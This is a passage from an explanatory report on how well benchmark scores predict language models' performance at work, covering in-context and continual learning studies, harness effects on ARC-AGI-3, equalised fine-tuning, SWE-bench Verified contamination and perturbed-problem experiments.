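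People and models also find different things hard. If people find one task easy and another hard, while models find the reverse, no single difficulty value can describe a task for both. Epoch's second component is slight evidence of such differences. Two of the benchmarks that count against "Claudiness" are VPCT, which almost anyone can solve because it only asks where a ball will land in a simple picture, and the hardest level of FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics problems that few people can attempt.

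A human examiner can normally assume that a candidate who solves the hardest problems could also solve the easiest. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that an average score can hide violations of this pattern in models. They recommend plotting a model's success rate against the difficulty of the task. They also propose a measure of "generality", which is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along the difficulty scale. In this invented example, three models try five tasks of rising difficulty:

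| Model | Tasks passed | Average score | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | .71 |
| B | 1, 3, 5 | 60% | .35 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 60% | .71 |

For model B, the successes are 2, 0 and 2 steps from their average difficulty, so the spread is √(4 + 0 + 4) = 2.83 and the generality is 1 ÷ 2.83 = .35. The measure distinguishes B, whose successes are scattered, from A, though both have the same average. But it gives A and C the same value, though A fails only the hard tasks and C only the easy ones. An employer would want to know which kind of model it was getting, so the full plot is more useful than the generality value.

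### Prediction without a human-like ability

Dhar and colleagues think evaluators should measure how broadly a model performs and give up the idea of an underlying intelligence. To support their claim that intelligence tests mislead, they show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, than in ratings from users who compare chatbots' answers. This is a reason not to rely on one kind of puzzle, but it is little evidence against a score that combines dozens of benchmarks.

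A combined score can be useful for language models, as it can for people, even if it doesn't reflect a single ability. Suppose rich schools do better than poor ones at both mathematics and swimming because they can pay for good teachers and a pool. A school's mathematics results will then help predict its swimming results, even though knowing algebra doesn't make pupils better swimmers. This works as long as rich schools spend money on both, but mathematics results wouldn't help predict how pupils do at a sport that no school teaches.

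Epoch describes two possibilities for models. On the "deep" view, a single underlying ability governs success on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. On the "contingent" view, developers have to work on each skill separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark results would look much the same either way. Epoch considers "Claudiness" weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although a model might also generalise well from such data.

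Epoch suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. It is hard to know which benchmarks are unusual, because developers don't publish everything their models were trained on. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so a collection of well-known benchmarks would be biased toward those.

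The distinction may make little difference to forecasts for ordinary commercial tasks, because developers have probably worked on something similar. It matters more for work that is new to everyone, as does the choice between rival explanations of the g factor. On the contingent view, a high general score would help predict performance on such work only as far as the work resembled tasks developers had trained the model for.

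## Do language models learn new work as a new employee does?

A new employee's GMA score is useful mainly because it predicts how well they will learn the job. A language model has usually done most of its learning before anyone gives it the job. Training sets its weights, which normally stay fixed after release. The model can still learn from its input and from notes it keeps, and the best models have become very good at this in short, self-contained tasks. The evidence that they keep improving over a series of work assignments is much weaker, and models with higher benchmark scores don't consistently learn more than models with lower scores.

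### Where a model gets its job knowledge

Suppose an insurer uses a model to process claims. The work requires knowing what a deductible is, how to apply a policy to a claim, and that this firm sends all water damage claims above $5,000 to a specialist. The model could acquire this knowledge in five places.

| Source | What the model could learn there | What persists | What is missing or limits it |
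|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on large amounts of text | What a deductible is | Whatever enters the weights, in every copy | Nothing about this firm's private rules, or about events after the developer collected the text |
| Later training on instructions and practice tasks | How to apply a policy to a claim | Whatever enters the weights, in every copy | Someone has to build the tasks and a reliable way to mark them |
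| In-context learning | The $5,000 rule, from a handbook or corrected claims in the input | Nothing, once the conversation ends or the text drops out | The input has a maximum length |
| Notes and retrieved documents | Lessons from last month's claims | The files, for as long as the firm keeps them | The model has to record the right lesson and find it again, and notes go out of date |
| Fine-tuning on the firm's own claims | Patterns that are hard to write down | Changed weights, in the firm's version only | New training can damage old skills |

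The software that assembles the model's input, carries out its actions and saves its notes is its harness. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes all learning by such a system with one formula:

(new weights, new saved state) = update(old weights, old saved state, experience)

In a person, every experience changes the brain a little. In most deployed models, only the saved state changes.

The damage to old skills in the last row is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers showed in 1989 that when a neural network learns tasks in sequence, training on a new task can overwrite what it learned earlier, because the tasks share the same weights. Later methods reduce the problem, for example by mixing old examples into the new training data or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones.

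Changing a model's weights during a task can work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that competitors in 2024 scored 53.5% on its first set of puzzles with models that trained briefly on each test's own examples. But the studies of learning at work described below kept the weights fixed, so they show what models can do with context and notes, not what fine-tuning on the job might add.

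### The job-knowledge path for a model

General mental ability (GMA) improves people's performance largely by helping them acquire job knowledge, which applicants do after the employer tests them. A language model gets both its benchmark score and much of its job knowledge from the same training. A model that passes an insurance exam may handle claims well simply because it already knows about insurance. In that case, the benchmark predicts performance well, but it is more a test of job knowledge than of the ability to learn.

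GMA tests also measure knowledge, such as vocabulary. Among people with similar schooling, those who know more words have usually learned more from similar opportunities, so vocabulary is a sign of how well they learn. Language models differ enormously in how much text they were trained on, so one model may know more than another because it learns better or because it was trained on more text.

The tracing rule shows when this matters. Suppose a benchmark score correlates .90 with the knowledge and skill a model already holds. Performance in a familiar job has a path of .70 from what the model holds and .20 from its capacity to learn on the job. In a job that is mostly new to the model, the two paths are reversed. With these invented figures, the benchmark would correlate with performance as follows:

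| | Familiar job | Mostly new job |
|---|---|---|
| Held knowledge and capacity to learn are unrelated | .63 | .18 |
| Held knowledge and capacity to learn correlate .50 | .72 | .50 |

The benchmark predicts performance well in the familiar job, but how well it does so in the new one depends on whether models that already know more also learn more.

### Do higher-scoring models learn more?

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured learning directly in *EvaLearn*. They wrote 648 problems and arranged them in 182 sequences of seven. Each sequence contained one type of problem, such as sliding-tile puzzles. Nine models first attempted every problem separately, then worked through the sequences. Before each new problem in a sequence, they saw the earlier ones, their own answers and feedback on their mistakes.

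| Model | Separate problems | In sequence with feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 64.8% | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4% | 35.6% | +7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 31.2% | 37.4% | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8% | 25.5% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 32.7% | +0.1 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 31.3% | 31.2% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5% | 41.5% | −2.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 57.1% | 51.6% | −5.5 |
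| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 46.4% | −9.3 |

Across the nine models, the correlation between the first score and the change is −.40. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.84 to .36, so a moderate positive relation is still possible. The method also pushes the correlation down, because a model that already solves 57% of the problems has less left to gain, and one that was lucky on the separate problems will seem to have learned less. Even so, two of the three strongest models got worse with experience. Dou and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length usually learn better, but the four such models in their table gained 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the other five.

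They also drew learning curves by fitting a straight line to each model's accuracy at the seven positions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest line, rising 2.08 percentage points per problem. Given the model's average of 35.6%, its line runs from about 29% on the first problem to about 42% on the seventh. The starting point is close to the 28.4% the model scored on separate problems, as expected if the rise comes from learning.

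Learning depended heavily on the type of problem. GPT-4o gained 18.0 points in mathematics, where feedback can identify the wrong step, but lost 3.1 in summarisation. Seven of the nine models got worse at summarising after seeing earlier attempts. The researchers suggest that summarising relies more on abilities learned in pretraining, and that more experience can interfere with them.

### Learning on work assignments

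*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks more like a job. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and is rewarded for using fewer, so it helps to remember the layout. Halfway through, the layout changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

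Each system did the tasks with its accumulated experience and again without it. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that experience produced:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The measure therefore allows for a strong model having less room to improve. The averages over six kinds of work included these:

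| What the system remembers | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything so far, kept in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Facts saved and retrieved by a tool called Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Everything so far, kept in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Everything so far, kept in the input | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% |
| A notepad the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| Everything so far, kept in the input | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% |
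| A playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
| Everything so far, kept in the input | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% |

Sonnet learned more than Opus, and Flash more than Pro, although Opus and Pro are their developers' larger and generally stronger models. The difference between Flash and Pro is well beyond the margin of error, and the difference between Sonnet and Opus is just beyond it. Asawa and colleagues also conclude that keeping the full history in the input beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepad and the playbook, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history.

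The best system, Sonnet with its full history, learned some tasks much better than others. In sales forecasting, its results improved by the third problem and stayed high. It improved steadily at mapping radio transmitters from 90 scans, because earlier scans could reveal transmitters that were silent in the current one. It learned almost nothing from the poker, programming and epidemiology tasks. Experts had judged the epidemiology task learnable, but the systems seemed to rely on accidental correlations in the data. More memory wouldn't fix that, since the model already had the evidence and misinterpreted it.

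Other benchmarks make the same kind of comparison. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) runs agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) through five streams of 100 tasks, both in sequence and independently, and lets them revise a store of reusable skills as they go. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines how an agent's experience of earlier machine-learning research tasks changes its approach to later ones.

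*Continual Learning Exam* has the largest set of realistic assignments, with 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer who maintains an old processor design has to list the bug fixes it lacks, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, get security approval, and write a notice for customers. Each later stage uses findings from earlier ones.

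With a second attempt after feedback, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.67% of all levels. It passed the first level in 86% of tasks and completed all five in 23%. This looks like a failure to learn, but the percentages are cumulative, so they can only fall. Dividing each by the one before gives the pass rate among tasks that reached that level:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
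|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every level passed so far | 86% | 57% | 39% | 33% | 23% |
| Passed, of those that reached the level | 86% | 66% | 69% | 85% | 70% |

The pass rate does not decline steadily after the first level. Experience may have offset the rising difficulty, or the tasks that reached the later levels may just have been the easier ones. To tell which, researchers would have to erase the agent's memory before each task and compare the results, but the main experiment lacks this control.

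The pass mark is also strict. A submission has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, so an agent with an independent 98% chance on each would pass only 58% of levels. The improvement on the second attempt isn't all learning either, because some failures are careless mistakes that a simple retry would fix. With that caveat, the results again show a difference between how well a model performs and how much it improves. Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points from feedback and a second attempt, compared with 5.5 for Opus 5, but Opus 5 still scored higher at the end.

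### ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence that models can learn something unfamiliar from experience comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment to work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

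For each game, at least two of ten members of the public completed every level on first sight. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

The score measures how much experience a player needs. For each completed level,

score = (actions a typical successful person took ÷ actions the model took)²

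A model that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best models hardly got started. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the launch scores compared models with the second-best of ten people. The foundation then adopted a baseline nearer the middle of those who finished, and its revised paper gives the top score as 0.50%. These are the results on private games, in order:

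| Model | What carried over between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Visible replies | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Visible replies | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Visible replies | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes the model chose to keep (Standard harness) | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private reasoning and a summary of long histories (Provider Adapter harness) | 99.9% |

The scores for Sol and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and those for Astra, released in September, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The rise took six months, and some of it may reflect practice on similar games, since developers knew the format by then.

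Astra kept notes on each game in a compact code of its own, listing the position of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. One entry gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

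People still learn far more cheaply. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers were paid about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

These results complicate the finding that stronger models don't learn more. Three successive OpenAI models, starting with GPT-5.5, scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. General capability and learning have risen together across generations, although smaller models sometimes learn more than larger ones from the same period. Correlations between benchmarks probably also weaken when the models being compared are close competitors.

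### Does the model learn, or the system around it?

With the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to the harness. It reports that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, well above its best result in the standard one.

OpenAI had already explained why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and it also discarded the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see most of what it had done but not why, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. An employee who kept a diary of her actions but forgot the reasoning behind them would be in a similar position. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and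 summarised the history instead of cutting it off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

The results for both models can be set side by side:

| | Official or standard harness | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

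The comparison is rough because the games and harnesses differ. But Astra played the harder games, so the difference between the models is, if anything, larger than it looks. Sol scored 38.3% with this kind of memory, so the harness alone doesn't explain Astra's 99.9%. The model has to work out the rules, and the harness determines how much of what it has worked out is available at its next move.

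A harness can also contain knowledge that people put there. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an experiment in which researchers at Duke University designed a harness after studying a few games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0.0% on another. The designers had done part of the learning. OpenAI's two settings are different, because any customer can use them for any task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings if the testers report them and their cost, but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

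The standard harness is fairer for comparing one company's models with another's, but letting models keep their reasoning between moves seems fairer when comparing them with people, because human players remember their thoughts too. A firm should care most about the result for the combination of model and harness it will use. In *Continual Learning Exam*, six models passed 28.2% of levels on average in one harness and 16.8% in another, so a score for the model alone would have been a poor guide to either.

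### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning means improving through a long series of tasks without losing earlier skills. Some people regard its absence as the main obstacle to AI doing whole jobs. After a year, an employee knows which customers exaggerate, which forms always contain mistakes and when to ignore the handbook. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and some of it is practised skill that a note can't capture. A model with fixed weights can keep only what fits in its notes or its input. Two findings by Asawa and colleagues support this view. The largest gain they found was about a quarter of the possible improvement, and systems often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback.

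Others think that long inputs, saved notes and frequent retraining will be enough. Employees also depend on files and reminders. Astra learned unfamiliar games without changing its weights, and keeping the full history often worked better than more elaborate memory. Larger inputs alone might therefore improve performance further. Developers can also train the next model on what the current one got wrong. Every copy of the new model could then use a lesson from one office, whereas each new employee has to learn it again.

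Rough arithmetic shows the difficulty with each remedy. Suppose a job involves reading and writing 20,000 words a day and the model's input holds 700,000 words. The input is full after 35 working days, and the system then has to summarise or discard earlier text. If a new model is released every six months, it takes three months on average before a lesson can enter the weights, and this can happen only if the firm is willing to share its records.

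The two sides also disagree about what is missing. Better storage solved the problem in the games, and it will solve it wherever models draw the right lessons and then lose them. But it will preserve mistakes where models draw the wrong lessons, as in the epidemiology task. The games are easier because their rules never change at random, feedback is immediate, and nothing from one game is needed in the next. Claims processing with written rules and quick corrections has some of the same advantages. In work where results arrive late and have many possible causes, those who doubt that memory is enough have the better case so far. But the work-like tests last only tens or hundreds of assignments, so neither side has evidence about the equivalent of a long career.

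### Fixed weights and exact copies

Fixed weights limit a model's learning, but they also keep its underlying ability the same, even over five years, apart from randomness in how it generates answers. Condition 5, that the ability stays stable until the work begins, therefore holds better for models than for people, provided that the provider doesn't replace the weights under the same product name and the firm keeps the same harness and settings. Copies with identical weights can still come to perform differently once they start keeping their own notes.

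Exact copies of a model also let a firm test condition 1, that the tested ability also drives later learning, in a way that no employer can with people. Nobody can measure how an experienced clerk would perform today without her experience. But a firm could give one copy of a model 50 past claims in their original order, let it keep its notes and corrections, and also give each claim to a fresh copy. The difference in their performance on the last ten claims would show how much the model had learned from the first forty.

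## What do task-specific training and changed rules do to a model's performance?

Training a model on problems like those in a test raises its score on that test, and developers do this to very different extents. When researchers gave 61 models the same preparation for each benchmark, the models' rankings became much more similar across benchmarks. Unequal practice therefore seems to hide part of the correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks. Practice also helps less when a task changes. In experiments where the usual solution stops working, almost every model does worse. Models with higher scores before the change still tend to score higher after it, but they don't reliably lose fewer points.

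Condition 4 requires that those being compared have had similar exposure to the test and none to the job. An employer tests a beginner and then watches her practise, whereas a model has done most of its practice before anyone tests it, and outsiders rarely know what it practised.

### Past papers and stolen papers

Suppose three equally good drivers take a written driving exam. Anna has read the rule book. Beth has read it too and worked through fifty past papers, so she knows how the questions are worded and which topics come up. Carl has a stolen copy of this year's paper. Beth's practice taught her something about the rules as well as the exam, while Carl's copy helps him only with the questions in it.

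*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies models in Beth's position. Developers increasingly train models on data relevant to benchmark tasks. The researchers call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves. But it distorts comparisons, since one family of models may look better than another only because its developers did more of it.

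Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. They found that this also largely removed cases of emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly above a certain model size. Unfamiliar formats could produce such a jump. A small model that can't handle four-option questions will score about 25%, the same as random guessing, regardless of what it has learned about the subject. After a little training on the format, its score reflects what it has learned, and scores rise gradually with model size.

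### The same preparation for 61 models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this remedy to 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 practice examples, then tested it on separate questions. They compared the rankings of the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models with those of the original models.

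They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from .52 to .76. Ignoring ties, this means the average share of pairs ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12%.

| | Original models | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (tau) | .52 | .76 |
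| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | .55 | .84 |
| Average agreement of NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, with the others | .23 | .74 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Giving every model the same preparation could reveal a general factor. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of general capability (variance 1), preparation for that benchmark (variance .35) and other specific influences (variance .15). If these are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is 1 ÷ 1.50 = .67. Equal preparation removes the .35, and the correlation rises to 1 ÷ 1.15 = .87.

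Some of the increase in agreement may come from more reliable rankings. Small models often score near chance on unfamiliar tests, so their ranking there is mostly noise. Training lifts them above chance, which would increase agreement even if all the models had started with the same preparation.

Another result suggests that the fine-tuning didn't create the common ranking. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted text published in 2025, after all the models had been released. For models without instruction tuning, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (tau = .78). For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was weaker (tau = .51).

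The COGITO study found nearly the opposite in people. After a hundred practice sessions, participants' scores on its tasks were less closely related to their scores on a separate reasoning test. But they had all started with little practice on those tasks, so there were no large differences in practice for the sessions to remove.

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on the first component rose with the computing power used to train them. Much of the common factor may therefore reflect scale, as in the earlier factor studies. We don't know whether equal preparation would also make rankings of today's leading models agree, because many of their developers don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune them.

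Zhang and colleagues measure what they call a model's potential. Their measure is useful to a firm that plans to train a model on its own claims or contracts before using it. A firm that will use the model without further training needs the ordinary score, because a model that could learn the work but hasn't will still make mistakes.

### Does reinforcement learning in one subject help in others?

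In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. Developers use it heavily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. If this training improves reasoning in general, a model trained on mathematics should also get better at other subjects, such as law.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains from reinforcement learning transfer to other kinds of task. They compared many published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and they also trained models on one subject and tested them on several. In both studies, the gains were large on tasks similar to the training data but inconsistent on others, and they could vanish when a subject required a different pattern of reasoning. A higher mathematics score after this kind of training is therefore weak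 evidence of improvement at other work. This conclusion may not hold for newer models trained on many subjects at once.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, question how much such training adds even within mathematics. Published versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning outscored the original model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave the original and the fine-tuned versions the same short course of reinforcement learning. Each model trained on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without answers, where it was rewarded for matching its own most frequent answer. The gap almost disappeared, except that models trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead.

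Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. They found that models did nearly as well on questions left out of the brief training, so the models hadn't merely adapted to particular questions. But that training was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It may have taught the original model the same skill that the other versions had already learned, in which case their lead was real. The experiment is better evidence that the original model needed little training to catch up than that the other versions were only more familiar with the task.

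### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in 2024, and for more than a year developers used it as a standard measure of programming ability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to different bugs. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside information, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.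 The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 percentage points for real improvement.

Some models had prior knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an option that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification number.

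The flawed tests made this exposure more damaging because passing them can depend more on memory than on skill. One test fails any solution that doesn't contain a function called "get_annotation", even though that name isn't in the problem description. A model that remembers the original fix can pass this test, while a skilled programmer who repairs the bug can still fail it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

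OpenAI's audit doesn't establish how many points exposure added to any model's score, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned may not use it during a test. Outsiders can't measure the effect either. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and that nobody else has access to the training data. Keeping test questions secret, as with the private games of ARC-AGI-3, doesn't prevent practice on similar ones.

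### Mathematics problems with a changed condition

One way to detect practice is to alter a familiar problem so that the practised solution gives the wrong answer. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems in a widely used benchmark of competition mathematics. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version usually has different numbers but can be solved by the original method. The hard version looks almost the same but needs another method.

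In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit side by side is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. This is true in a third of the side-by-side arrangements, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

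The last two columns compare the hard version with the original.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 | 24% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% | 21.2 | 27% |
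| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% | 31.5 | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 22.6 | 40% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 43.7% | 40.1% | 17.2% | 26.5 | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9% | 41.9% | 26.5% | 15.4 | 37% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 37.3% | 33.3% | 13.6% | 23.7 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 26.5 | 73% |
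| Mathstral-7B | 36.6% | 36.2% | 14.7% | 21.9 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 15.8 | 57% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 11.8 | 45% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 15.4 | 73% |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 12.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 5.4 | 42% |

MetaMath's results are an example of memorisation. Some of the 279 problems came from the part of the benchmark published for training, and the rest from the part reserved for testing. MetaMath solved 32% of the training problems and 5% of the test problems. After the simple change, it solved 7% of the training problems and 8% of the test problems, so its advantage on the training problems had disappeared. o1-mini did equally well on both kinds even before the change.

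Models' scores on the original problems correlate .97 with their scores on the hard versions, so the ranking hardly changes. The original scores correlate only .21 with the number of points lost, because the nine models in the middle lost the most, 25 points on average, compared with 18 for the five strongest and 12 for the four weakest. But stronger models tend to lose a smaller share of their original score (a correlation of −.80).

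Both patterns would appear if the hard versions were harder by the same amount for every model. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, an increase in difficulty that lowers a score of 50% to 24% would lower 94% to 83% and 13% to about 5%. In log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), these drops are all the same size. The observed drop on this scale averages 1.2 for the strongest group, 1.2 for the middle group and 1.0 for the weakest. Stronger models therefore do better on the changed problems mainly because they do better on hard problems generally.

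Huang and colleagues wrote the hard versions to require more advanced mathematics, so the drop in performance reflects both the added difficulty and the models' continued use of the old method. They read 20 errors from each of two models, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. The models are old and the samples are small, but such errors plausibly make up a growing share of the total as models make fewer ordinary mistakes.

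### Computer tasks in an altered environment

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, made similar changes to tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They took tasks that GPT-5.5 could already do, found something its solution relied on, and changed it. For example, if the solution saved its results in a particular folder, they might make that folder read-only. They left the instructions and the standard of success the same and did not tell the agent about the change. They kept an altered task only if the original solution failed and another one worked.

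The next table shows how many points each model lost on tasks from three collections, with its success rates in the usual and altered environments in brackets.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
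| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |

On the first collection, GPT-5.4-mini did 5 points better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the usual environment and 12 points worse in the altered one. An employer who chose between them on the ordinary score would have picked the model that copes worse with change. Across all the models, though, the ordinary score is a good guide to performance after the change. These are its correlations with three outcomes, calculated from the two studies' results:

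| Tasks | Models | Score after the change | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb | 18 | .97 | .21 | −.80 |
| Endless Terminals | 7 | .92 | −.69 | −.85 |
| TB-Lite | 7 | .98 | −.36 | −.93 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 7 | .97 | −.08 | −.90 |

None of the correlations with points lost is statistically significant, because with only seven models a correlation has to exceed about .75. GPT-5.5's results look better than they should, because Singh and colleagues kept only tasks that it could solve at least once in both environments.

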